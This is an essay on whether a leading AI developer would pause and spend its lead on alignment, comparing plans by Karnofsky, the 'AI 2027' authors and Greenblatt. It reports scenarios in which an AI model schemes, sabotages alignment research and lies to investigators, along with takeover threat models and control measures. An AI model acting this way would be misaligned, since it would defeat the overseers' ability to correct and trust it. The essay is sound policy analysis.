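# Whether the leader of an AI race would spend its lead on alignment

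## What is the claim that a lead buys time for alignment?

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). People who want a particular company or country to stay ahead often give safety as one of their reasons. They argue that a developer with rivals close behind has to hurry, while one with a large lead can pause for some months to make a powerful system safe before anyone uses it or builds on it. This requires the leader to be able to pause and to choose to do so.

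"Safe" in this argument mostly means aligned. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train a modern model on large amounts of data rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so they have to test it to find out how it behaves. Ortutay (2026) explained the term to newspaper readers in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, which reported that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve its alignment.

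### Why the work takes time, and why a developer might skip it

Some safety work can start years before a powerful system exists, but some cannot. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom considered a safeguard that developers can invent or install only once the rest of the system is highly developed, and supposed that designing, building and testing it would take six more months. If a team with close competitors takes those six months, a less careful team may overtake it. The more teams there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without the safeguard.

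Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, added that making a system safe can also make it perform worse. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe version, its developer can fall behind even after finishing the safety work. Only a developer with some slack can accept that slowdown.

Developers with close rivals may still take care. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's earlier book, includes a reply by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who thought that firms might invest heavily in safety out of self-interest, for example because customers reward it. The guide also points out that a developer who expects an unsafe system to ruin the winner along with everyone else has a selfish reason to take some care. Still, the competitive pressure is real, and the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, warn that talk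 of a race with China gives an excuse to companies that wanted to cut safety work anyway.

### Spending a lead

The leader, or frontrunner, is the company or country that currently has the most capable AI systems, released or not. Its lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability, usually counted in months. The leader spends (some writers say "burns") its lead when it slows or stops capability work and uses the time for safety, which lets rivals catch up by the same amount.

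Suppose a leader reaches some level of capability nine months before its nearest rival will, and pauses there for six months.

| Month | Leader | Rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reaches the level and pauses | Nine months short of it | 9 months |
| 6 | Resumes from the same level | Three months short of it | 3 months |
| 9 | Three months' progress beyond it | Reaches it | 3 months |

Suppose a developer with a nine-month lead pauses for six months to work on safety. It would still be three months ahead. If it instead slowed to half speed for those six months, it would lose three months of its lead and keep six. Both results hold only if the rival keeps its old pace. The gap would close faster if the rival stole the leader's model or hired its idle researchers.

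### The premises

Written out, the argument needs six premises, and each can fail in its own way.

1. Someone has a lead. This is false if ideas spread about as fast as the leader produces them. Arbel and Tokson cite o1, the first of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own. The economist Robin Hanson had a more general doubt, which Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, quotes: intelligence is a collection of many mental skills with no single place to improve it, so no one project could improve vastly faster than the rest of the world.

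2. The lead is at least as long as the work needs. This is false if alignment takes years and leads last months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, holds exactly that view. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. Other plans get by with far fewer months.

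3. The leader knows this. It has to estimate how far back its rivals are, though they keep their best work private, and how long the remaining safety work will take, though nobody has done it before. A leader who is nine months ahead and believes it is two months ahead will behave like one who is two months ahead.

4. Time turns into safety. This is false if researchers do not know what to do with the time, or if the dangerous errors appear only in systems too powerful to experiment on. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the website of a book against building superintelligence, makes both objections: today's engineers lack the scientific understanding, and a problem that would normally take a lot of trial and error leaves no room here for error. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* has a related worry about speed. If an AI improves itself from roughly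 human level to godlike ability overnight, its developers never get to debug one version before the next arrives.

5. The leader prefers safety to the other things a lead can buy. This is false if the people in charge want money, power or a still longer lead more, or if they sincerely think the present system is safe enough.

6. The safer system then holds up against those who follow. This is false if a careless rival arrives a few months later with something as powerful and unaligned, and the leader can neither stop it nor defend against it. Bostrom's answer in 2017 was that the frontrunner might use its remaining time to bring about enough global coordination to keep less desirable systems from ever starting up. Arbel and Tokson see how much that asks. AI competition has no finish line, they argue, and the only lasting way to win a military race of this kind is to disable the competitor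 permanently.

The second and fourth premises can be partly true. Half the time the work needs may still provide some of the safety, and a short pause can be worth taking even if it leaves the problem unsolved. This is less true of the sixth, because aligning one company's system does not by itself align another's. The premises are also connected, since a longer lead makes the second more likely to hold and a misjudgment under the third less harmful.

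### From Bostrom to Aschenbrenner

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, discussed leads mainly as a source of power. He asked whether the first project to build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people in practically every field, would gain enough of an advantage to dominate the world. He looked at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, such as the atomic bomb and the first human spaceflight, and found that the leading superpower was ahead of the other by about one month to about sixty months.

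Bostrom then gave an example in which a project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. After nine months it reaches a "crossover point", where the AI begins to do most of the work of improving itself, and the rest takes three months. A leader with a six-month lead finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom compared the two projects to cyclists on a hill, where the gap widens once the first starts downhill. In his example, the leader uses that moment to disable competing projects. With the same numbers, a more patient leader could pause for three months at the crossover and still finish just as the rival got there.

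In a later chapter, Bostrom argued that superintelligence would be less risky if it arrived later, because researchers would have longer to work on control. But he expected the risk to fall significantly over a "multidecadal timeframe", which is weak support for the idea that six months would do much. In his 2017 paper, he linked a lead to extra time, since a developer with a lead could pause for some months.

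Leopold Aschenbrenner made this into an argument about American strategy. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control superhuman AI, and he published a book-length manuscript, *Situational Awareness*, on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*). In it he wrote that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". He wrote "too" because military power came first in his reasoning. He thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the technological edge with which an American-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in 1991, and that a lead of only months might be as decisive if the transition were fast enough.

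Because that transition would be dangerous, he expected that developers might have to delay by six months at some critical moments, or move a large share of their computing power from making AI more capable to aligning it. He thought the United States would have no margin for this if it led by only two months, and would almost certainly race on for fear of China. With a two-year lead, it could "cash in" part of the lead to get safety right. He dismissed a safety treaty as fanciful while the race was close, since either side could win everything by secretly breaking out of it. He expected a deal later, once China could see that it had lost. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of the technology, in return for limits on its spread.

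Aschenbrenner said a treaty would be unstable if a few months could decide who dominates the world, but for the same reason it would be very risky for the leader to give up even a month of its lead. His answer was a lead long enough that the leader could spare some of it. He showed why such a leader would be able to slow down, but said much less about why it would want to. *Against racing to AGI*, which quotes him as the model of the position it rejects, also disputes his premises. It argues that racing would make technical safety research less effective, and that the winner might not come to dominate the losers.

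In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says he thinks a leading company can pull others toward safer practices more forcefully, but he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. So a company might gain six months on its rivals through a push that brings dangerous systems a year closer for everyone, leaving it with less time overall despite its lead.

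### What else a lead can buy

The most ordinary alternative to spending a lead on alignment is using it to make a profit. The best model attracts customers and investors, and a pause gives competitors a chance to win them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the AI industry as an outright race for market share and investors' cash, and notes that Anthropic was winning it while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. Amodei replies that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. A company can keep selling its current model while it holds back the next one, so a pause conflicts less with profit in the first weeks than it does later.

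A leader can instead use its best AI to build better AI and so extend its lead. On Bostrom's hill, the gains from doing this are largest just past the crossover, which is about when a pause for safety would be most useful. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the gains would compound for long, given diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity. If they are right, a leader gives up less by pausing. A leader may also be tempted to put off spending its lead on safety for a more respectable reason. If it expects the worst danger next year, it has a good reason to save its lead until then, and next year it may have the same reason again. It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell why a leader has not spent its lead.

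Governments may want military advantage. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of defense, has ordered the integration of AI into a variety of military systems, arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Arbel and Tokson). This directly contradicts the fifth premise, and Hegseth is an official of the country whose lead is supposed to buy time for alignment.

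The last rival use of a lead is bargaining power. Aschenbrenner wanted to keep the lead until China had no choice but to negotiate, which is a reason not to spend much of it beforehand. Lifland would instead pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

### A company's lead and a country's lead

Much of the argument fails to distinguish a company's lead over other companies from its country's lead over other countries. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that American companies at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company's executives and board can spend its lead over other companies, but they can spend at most part of their country's lead,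 because domestic rivals keep developing AI.

An American company might be three months ahead of a second American company and nine months ahead of the best Chinese one. If it alone pauses for six months, the second company catches up after three and is three months ahead by the end. The American lead over China has then shrunk from nine months to six, and the new leader has done no extra safety work. If the government instead made both companies pause for six months, the country would lose six months of its nine-month lead, but both companies would have time for safety work and the first would keep its three-month lead over the second.

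Someone who wants America ahead of China so that there is time for safety is therefore counting on a law or an agreement among the companies, because no company can decide alone to use the lead that way. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up, with democratic governments and industry governing the pace together. He also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, so under his plan the lead over China limits how much the democracies can slow down.

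## How many months do the proposals assume?

Plans that put a number on the lead assume anywhere from one month to about ten years, depending mostly on who holds it. They assume at most two years for a single company, one to three for the US government, and about ten for governments acting together. Detailed plans have been scarce. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, thought it plausible that AI could replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027, and worried that so few detailed plans for that case were public.

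### Karnofsky's six months to two years

The earliest plan compared here is *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) by Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It asks what a leading company should do if it has good reason to think it could build transformative AI within a year. Transformative AI is AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky assumes the company, which he calls Magma (a name borrowed from the researcher Ajeya Cotra), has more than six months but less than two years before there is much chance of anyone else deploying such a system.

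Karnofsky gave Magma two aims: to keep its own system from taking control from people, and to reduce the chance that a less careful company's system would do so. A safe system would help with the second aim because Magma could use it to make the wider economy harder for a hostile AI to attack, to find better alignment methods and share them with competitors, or to help governments detect and stop dangerous projects.

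Magma needs the time for training and checking. It would search for situations that might tempt the system to misbehave and train it not to. It would also have different AI systems check one another, and spend perhaps a hundred times the usual effort rechecking work that had already passed inspection. Some of this takes a long time however many people or computers a company has. AIs might find and patch particular security holes quickly, but a secure operating system would take much longer to develop, and people would need time to judge disagreements between AIs.

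Karnofsky did not say when a pause should start. Magma's time starts before the system exists, so only part of it is a lead in the sense used here. If Magma needs ten months to build the system and its nearest rival is twelve months from deploying one, Magma has two months to work on the finished system.

He also listed the caution of the main developers among the things that mattered most and that he was unsure about, and he did not argue that Magma would be careful. He thought Magma might gain a lot by continuing the safety work well past what making a useful product could easily justify, in which case a company that did only as much as its customers required would stop too early. He thought companies' attitudes might change after, for example, a few serious accidents that fell short of a global catastrophe.

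### The two-month lead in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives its leader much less time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors published this detailed scenario in April 2025 with two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". The leader is a fictional American company, OpenBrain. The scenario puts other companies three to nine months behind it. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026 and only two months behind by October 2027.

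By then OpenBrain has a model called Agent-4 that can speed up AI research 70-fold, and its safety researchers suspect the model is working against them. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the model had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a pause could hand the lead to China. Then a whistleblower leaks a memo about the researchers' suspicions to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House, which also fears OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, sets up a committee of company managers and officials to oversee the company. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess.

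OpenBrain first stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing a memory. It brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies. After shutting Agent-4 down, the company trains a weaker model, Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read in plain English. Safer-1 makes research only 20 times faster, and by December OpenBrain has lost its lead. In January 2028, about three months after the vote, it has Safer-2, which is readable and aligned.

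So in this story OpenBrain does about three months of work with a two-month lead. It can do this because the US government intervenes. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the projects of the top five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. By February OpenBrain's newest model speeds up research 200 times and DeepCent's 150 times, and OpenBrain has regained its lead. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned too, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it settles for a quick fix that does not work.

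The three-month figure also assumes that AIs do most of the thinking and all of the programming. The authors say that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same work alone. Without AI researchers of that quality, a three-month pause would achieve far less.

In April 2028, OpenBrain has a superintelligent system, Safer-4. Other AIs wrote most of its safety tests, and some people beg for more time to check them. But DeepCent is close behind, and OpenBrain does not slow down a second time.

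The authors wrote AI 2027's race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they looked for the most likely way people could stay in control from the same starting point. They thought slowing down was the better choice, but they did not recommend that ending as a plan. The dates were also uncertain. The authors later explained that 2027 had been the single most likely year in their forecast, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

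### Greenblatt's Plans A to D

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted plans by how much political will they require. Greenblatt described a series of situations in which governments and companies do less and less about the danger of a misaligned AI taking over, each with a different amount of time for safety work.

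In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years. The countries involved invest heavily in safety and let AI capabilities grow slowly and under control. Nobody has to spend a lead in the strict sense, because the agreement slows the followers as well as the leader.

Plan B relies on the US government to secure one to three years of lead for concentrated safety work, and to keep American companies from using that time to race each other.

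In Plan C, a company leads by two to nine months and uses that time to work on misalignment. This situation most closely matches the usual argument for having a careful company in front. Greenblatt does not expect the company to finish that work before its lead runs out. It aims for a quick handoff of AI development and safety work to AI systems, and he accepts that the handoff may be "janky", or makeshift.

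In Plan D, there is almost no institutional support. The company keeps racing, while a small team inside it with limited computing power tries to get useful safety research out of the company's AIs and prepare a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. The team does not control the lead, so it has no months to spend. Greenblatt adds a Plan E for the case where almost nobody is making a dedicated effort, and the main task there is to create more political will.

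Plan A allows at least thirteen times as much time as Plan C, and Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover rise from each plan to the next. After weighing how likely and how dangerous each situation is, he still concludes that people should work mainly on Plans C and D. He therefore considers the staff and leaders of AI companies very important, since under Plan C they decide whether to spend the lead.

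### The Plan C roadmap

In July 2026, Greenblatt and several of the people behind "AI 2027" published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It recommends a version of Plan A in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen also wrote a supplement, an alignment roadmap for a company without this government help. They call it a very rough, work-in-progress draft, but it gives far more detail than the other plans on how a company might use a lead of a few months.

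The roadmap makes two main assumptions. The first is that a responsible company is in front, with leaders who will make major sacrifices to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months. Even these leaders lean towards going ahead, and will accept a large chance of takeover to improve their chances of winning. The second is that some competitor, American or foreign, would overtake the company within 1 to 12 months, compared with 2 to 9 months in Greenblatt's earlier Plan C. The roadmap also applies if the US government regulates AI companies as strictly as it can without losing to China, but is unwilling to sabotage Chinese projects.

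Greenblatt and Larsen divide the company's path into four phases.

1. Preparation has already begun. It lasts until AI speeds up the labour of AI research and development by more than three times, or can do almost everything that a fairly senior research engineer at the company did in early 2025. Until then, they think, AIs are too weak to threaten humanity directly and too weak to transform safety research.

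2. Mitigation and elicitation comes next. AIs can now cause serious harm if they scheme, which means that they hide their aims from their developers and work against them. They can also do a lot of valuable research. The company keeps making its AIs more capable while it guards against scheming and tries to get good safety work out of them, which is what "elicitation" means here.

3. The pause starts when AIs are capable enough that a handoff would work if they were also aligned. At a minimum they must be able to automate AI research and the continuing technical work on safety. The company stops increasing their general abilities and uses most of its lead to align them and make them better at safety work.

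4. The last phase begins with the handoff. From then on the AIs develop their own successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions, and the people in the company no longer need an overall strategy.

The company pauses this late partly because more capable AIs can do more of the safety work. The reason not to wait longer, as Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues, is that people eventually lose the ability to control more capable systems, and handing the job over is safest when the AIs are only slightly more capable than it requires. It is hard to predict when a company will reach this point. Larsen's 80% range for how much AIs will be speeding up AI research by then is 5 to 100 times, and he is "pretty uncertain" even about that.

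A slowdown can also begin before the threshold. A company with an unusually large lead could pause once before the threshold and again on reaching it. If the company's security is poor and China's progress comes mostly from stolen models and methods, slowing down early barely shrinks the company's lead, because China slows down too. American companies could then match the pace China would manage by itself. They might never stop completely, but they would still give up much of the lead they could have had.

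The pause before the handoff has no fixed length. The company has to weigh how much safety another month would add against the risk that a competitor overtakes it. It should pause for longer if its AIs seem likely to be scheming, and for less time if its rivals turn out to be closer than it thought, even though the safety work is no nearer to being finished.

### Why some of the lead has to remain

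Suppose a company reaches the threshold six months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for all six. It hands over to aligned AIs on the day the rival gets an equally capable system, which may be misaligned. The company's AIs have to check the more powerful successors they build, and each week of checking puts them a week behind the rival's AIs, which can skip this step. If the company had kept a month or two of its lead, its AIs could do some of this checking without losing the lead.

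Greenblatt and Larsen see four ways for the AIs to reach safety from there. If alignment takes few extra resources, the leader can give its methods to competitors, who then have little reason to refuse them. If it takes many, competitors who are racing hard will not use the methods, and the leader has to outrun them, get governments to regulate them or sabotage their projects. Sabotage includes the possibility that the leading company takes over the world. The leader therefore needs enough remaining lead for a contest with the other developers as well as more safety research, and the roadmap gives no estimate of how many weeks that would take.

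The company can try to get more time while it works. In the second and third phases, Greenblatt and Larsen want it to use some of its AI labour to develop ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement, and to demonstrate the dangers to governments. Success would move the world from Plan C towards Plan B or Plan A. They also list weapons research that could extend a country's lead, and call it obviously dangerous.

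The proposal that assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months acknowledges that its plan makes the best of limited resources and does not ensure a high degree of safety. It says that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". A company following the plan would sometimes go ahead despite a substantial risk because it thought that waiting, and letting less careful rivals go first, was more dangerous.

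### The plans compared

| Plan | Lead or delay, in months | Who holds it | When the slowdown starts | What the time is for | Is the leader willing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | More than 6, less than 24 | One company | No fixed point | Careful training, testing and checks by other AIs | Left uncertain |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | 2, over China | One company under a joint committee | After signs that its best model is misaligned | Replacing that model with an aligned one | Explained by a leak, public pressure and fear |
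| Greenblatt, Plan A | About 120 | Countries under an agreement | No fixed point | Large safety investment and slow, controlled progress | Assumed of governments |
| Greenblatt, Plan B | 12 to 36 | The United States | No fixed point | Concentrated safety work | Assumed of the US government |
| Greenblatt, Plan C | 2 to 9 | Leading company | Before handoff | Work on misalignment and a quick handoff | Assumed |
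| Greenblatt, Plan D | None set aside | Leading company, which keeps racing | Never | A small team's research and preparation for handoff | No |
| Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap | 1 to 12 | Leading company | When AIs could run AI development if aligned | Making those AIs safe to hand over to | Assumed |

### Where the numbers come from

The numbers in the table come from premises, forecasts and scenarios, not from adding up estimates of how long each part of the remaining safety work will take. Karnofsky's six months to two years is a premise about when others might deploy a similar system. "AI 2027" takes its two months from a forecast of how the American and Chinese projects would develop, and its three months of alignment work from its authors' idea of a hopeful ending. Greenblatt matched his lead times to levels of political will. The 1 to 12 months in the roadmap is the time until a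 competitor overtakes the company, and Greenblatt and Larsen say that it is not enough for the work.

The ten years in "AI 2040" are probably closest to an estimate of what safety requires. Lifland, one of its authors, thinks many years are needed, so a plan that offered only months would have made little sense, at least to him. But ten is a round number. Bostrom's six months for a late safeguard was also the time the work itself would take, but he only supposed that figure.

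The roadmap bases one figure on how long the work would take, but it is for a different solution, whole brain emulation. This would mean copying a human brain in software, so that human minds could work at the speed of AIs and people would not have to trust an AI's judgment on questions they cannot check. The roadmap estimates, with very low confidence, that this could be achieved three to five years after fairly powerful AIs exist, given an enormous effort that might cost trillions of dollars. The longest lead in Plan C is one year, and the roadmap describes emulation as almost hopeless under that plan.

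The numbers in the company plans, which range from a few months to two years, mostly reflect how close the competition is, so it would be a mistake to read them as independent estimates of how long alignment takes. The planners might have chosen much the same numbers even if they had thought alignment took thirty years.

### The willing leader

"AI 2027" is the only single-company plan that gives the leader reasons to change its mind, and even after the leak and the public backlash, four of the ten committee members vote against slowing down. Greenblatt's Plan C and the roadmap start with a company that is already willing, which is reasonable in a guide for such a company, but neither gives a reason to expect that the leading company will be willing.

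Greenblatt and Larsen think that something much less reasonable than their plan will happen in practice. They guess that companies will raise capabilities past the point where they ought to pause, but will put off a deliberate handoff because they want to keep people involved. Control would then pass to the AIs anyway, as people became too slow to follow events, and nobody would have checked beforehand whether the AIs were ready.

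The roadmap also considers a company that spends more than its whole lead. It would stop increasing capabilities, let its rivals overtake it and put all its resources into safety research that it could give to whoever ends up in front. Greenblatt and Larsen call this "self immolation". The sacrifice would show governments and competitors that the company's concern was serious, but the new leader might not use the research well. They find it quite plausible that this strategy will look obviously right in hindsight, but quite unlikely that any company would be willing to follow it, because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead.

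## How much safety would those months buy?

The number of months in these plans gives little idea of what a developer could do with the time. A pause improves safety only if researchers use it to find out how a model misbehaves, change its training and check whether the change worked.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes this work as a loop. Developers train a model to be helpful and honest, then audit it with many independent methods, such as examining its internal activity or trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit turns up a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the later stages of training and try again. More months allow more rounds, and more time to investigate in each one.

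Repeated rounds can also make the tests less reliable, because each round favours models that pass the audits, whether they are aligned or just evade them. A developer with excellent versions of many different tests could plausibly run thousands of rounds, according to Anthropic, while one with only two or three tests might be fooled after a handful. Extra months are therefore worth more to a company that has already built good tests.

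### Early months and late months

Time is more useful when researchers can study systems like the ones they worry about. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 for this reason. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn an almost endless amount from the models of 2026. Stronger AIs can also do more of the safety research themselves.

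For both reasons, Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap puts the pause just before the handoff. They see little to gain from making the AIs even smarter before pausing, because people would have to understand the AIs' results before relying on them, and smarter AIs would mostly have to wait for people to catch up.

One argument for stopping earlier is that a dangerous system might arrive before the company reaches its chosen stopping point. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The roadmap relies on control techniques, safeguards meant to stop even a misaligned AI from doing serious harm, and these might fail too soon. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some of that risk in order to have more time at the end.

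The lead might also be gone by then. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it means to race to the most capable AI it can control and then spend its lead. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month by then.

Progress may also be very fast at that stage, so even a short delay could mean giving up a lot of it. Greenblatt points out that a country with far more computing power than its adversary could devote as much to capabilities as the adversary does and use the rest for safety. But once AIs do the research, even cutting the computing power for capabilities by a factor of five or ten might not gain much calendar time.

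How much safety the company gains also depends on what it stops doing. The AI Futures Project has modelled how long various measures would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland reports that postponing a pre-training run by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, while continuing other research gives a median delay of only two to three days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

A waiting period adds more delay, because for a time it stops each new AI model from helping to build the next one. If a company observed a 14-day waiting period throughout the phase of fastest progress, the model predicts that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians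 of wide distributions, but a six-week pause can add less delay than a much shorter waiting period applied to every AI model.

### Why fast AI researchers may not make research fast

AIs will speed up some kinds of safety research more than others. In *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes empirical research (designing and running experiments), conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it), and the engineering work of making a particular system more aligned. He expects AI agents to do much of the empirical work soon. Conceptual work is harder to automate because there is no clear signal of progress to train on. He counts designing benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to score models, as conceptual work.

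Suppose a research programme would take people twelve months, with half the time spent running experiments and half spent deciding what to test and interpreting the results. The two kinds of work alternate, since each result shapes the next question. If AIs ran the experiments ten times faster and everything else stayed at human speed, the experiments would take 0.6 months instead of six, the other work would still take six, and the whole programme would take 6.6 months. (All these numbers are invented.)

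A company that paused for six months would get through 10.9 months of work at the human pace. This is a gain, but AIs that are ten times faster have made the research less than twice as fast. If a share *s* of the work stays at human speed and AIs do the rest *k* times faster, a pause of *T* months yields *T* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) months of work at the human pace. Computer engineers call this relation Amdahl's law.

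| What AI speeds up | Human-pace work done in a six-month pause |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months |
| Half the work, 10 times faster | 10.9 months |
| Half the work, 100 times faster | 11.9 months |
| Half the work 10 times faster, the other half twice as fast | 20 months |
| Nine-tenths of the work, 10 times faster | 31.6 months |

Speeding up the experiments by another factor of ten adds only one month of work, while doubling the speed of the judgement adds nine. If half the work stays at human speed, a six-month pause can't yield more than twelve months of work, however fast the AI is.

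The same arithmetic weakens one of the arguments for waiting. If AIs only doubled the speed of experiments, a month's pause would yield 1.3 months of work, compared with 1.8 months once they ran experiments ten times faster. Pausing later would therefore yield about a third more work, which might not justify the risk of waiting. The better argument for a late pause is that researchers would have the right systems to study.

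The slowdown ending of "AI 2027" packs many years of human research into three months. If "many years" means five, the research has to go twenty times faster overall, so at most a twentieth of the work can stay at human speed.

The example leaves out the human time that automation would free. Anthropic describes human researchers as the bottleneck in alignment, since working on well-specified problems leaves them less time for vaguer and riskier ideas that need their judgement. If AIs take over the experiments, more people can work on the slow half. If that doubles its speed, the company gets the twenty months in the table's fourth row. But some thinking is hard to divide among many people. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a post from 2025, lists among its crucial questions whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research that has to happen in sequence. If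 it does, a six-month pause would cover only a small part of the work, however many researchers the company hired.

### How much risk would be left?

People who have thought about this for years disagree about how much time alignment needs, and few of them give numbers. Greenblatt gave some in a reply to Amodei (2026), who in *The Adolescence of Technology* expressed deep belief in humanity's ability to prevail and warned against "doomerism", in which he included quasi-religious thinking about AI risks. Greenblatt answered that it was reasonable to think the risk very high. He puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%, and would still put it at perhaps 20% if Anthropic had a three-month lead. He thinks it would be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years, spent well on safety, but he does not expect anyone to have that long.

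The 20% applies to a scenario that Greenblatt calls optimistic for Anthropic, with Anthropic in the lead, while the 40% covers all possible scenarios, so comparing them does not establish that three months halve the risk. Isolating the effect of the lead would require his estimate for a scenario where Anthropic's rivals are level with it, which he did not give.

His main reason for worry is that present methods would probably fail on AIs far beyond human ability, and that such AIs could come soon after AI research is automated. People might not be able to tell what these systems were doing, even after a long investigation. Evidence from current models, Amodei's gold mine, might also be a poor guide if many years of progress happened in a single year.

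However, a developer does not have to align such a system directly. *Putting up Bumpers* proposes aligning AIs that are about as good as human experts, then having them help align stronger ones. The plan assumes that known techniques can catch serious misalignment in expert-level AIs before it does irreversible harm, and the paper acknowledges that this assumption is likely to start failing once AIs are substantially superhuman at reasoning. Much therefore depends on how much alignment work the expert-level AIs can do before anyone builds the stronger ones, and the leader can control how long they have only while it stays ahead.

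Lifland wants many years because he thinks nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AIs speeding up the research. Anthropic came close to agreeing in 2025, when it wrote that solving the problem definitively "could easily take many years". But Lifland is asking how to make the risk very small, and less time could still reduce it. If, to use invented figures, three months cut the risk of takeover from 20% to 15%, the situation would still be horribly dangerous, but the three months would have been very well spent.

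Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, do not think a lead of any plausible length would help. On the website If Anyone Builds It, they compare AI developers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, who neglected their safety manuals but had a machine that physicists understood. They say no one could write such a manual for a modern AI. They also think it doesn't matter whether a well-meaning company builds the AI first, because an AI does not pick up the preferences of whoever is nearby.

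Developers can make mistakes on weaker models, recover and learn. Those lessons help to the extent that the last system people can safely experiment on resembles the first one they can't. The lessons are most likely to carry over if the pause comes late. If the two systems differ in an important way that nobody has thought to test, more months with the weaker one may just make its developers more confident.

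Amodei is far more hopeful, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero. In his view, the danger of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He also thinks well-made AIs would be among the best defences against badly made ones. These are sensible reasons to expect care to reduce risk, but they do not establish how small the risk would become. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

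Amodei's position is the most hopeful of these four, but it also depends on having a fair amount of time. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. One company could not normally get that much time by spending its own lead, because American companies are usually only a few months apart. The time would have to come from a slowdown across the industry, which he proposes partly so that developers need not sacrifice their commercial advantage.

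### What AI researchers achieved in 2026

Experiments from 2026 suggest how quickly the automated part of the work can go. In one study, Anthropic set nine AI agents to work in parallel on how to use a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one, a problem with a clear score. After about 800 hours of combined work, which cost $18,000, the agents had closed 97% of the gap between a weakly supervised model and one trained on correct answers.

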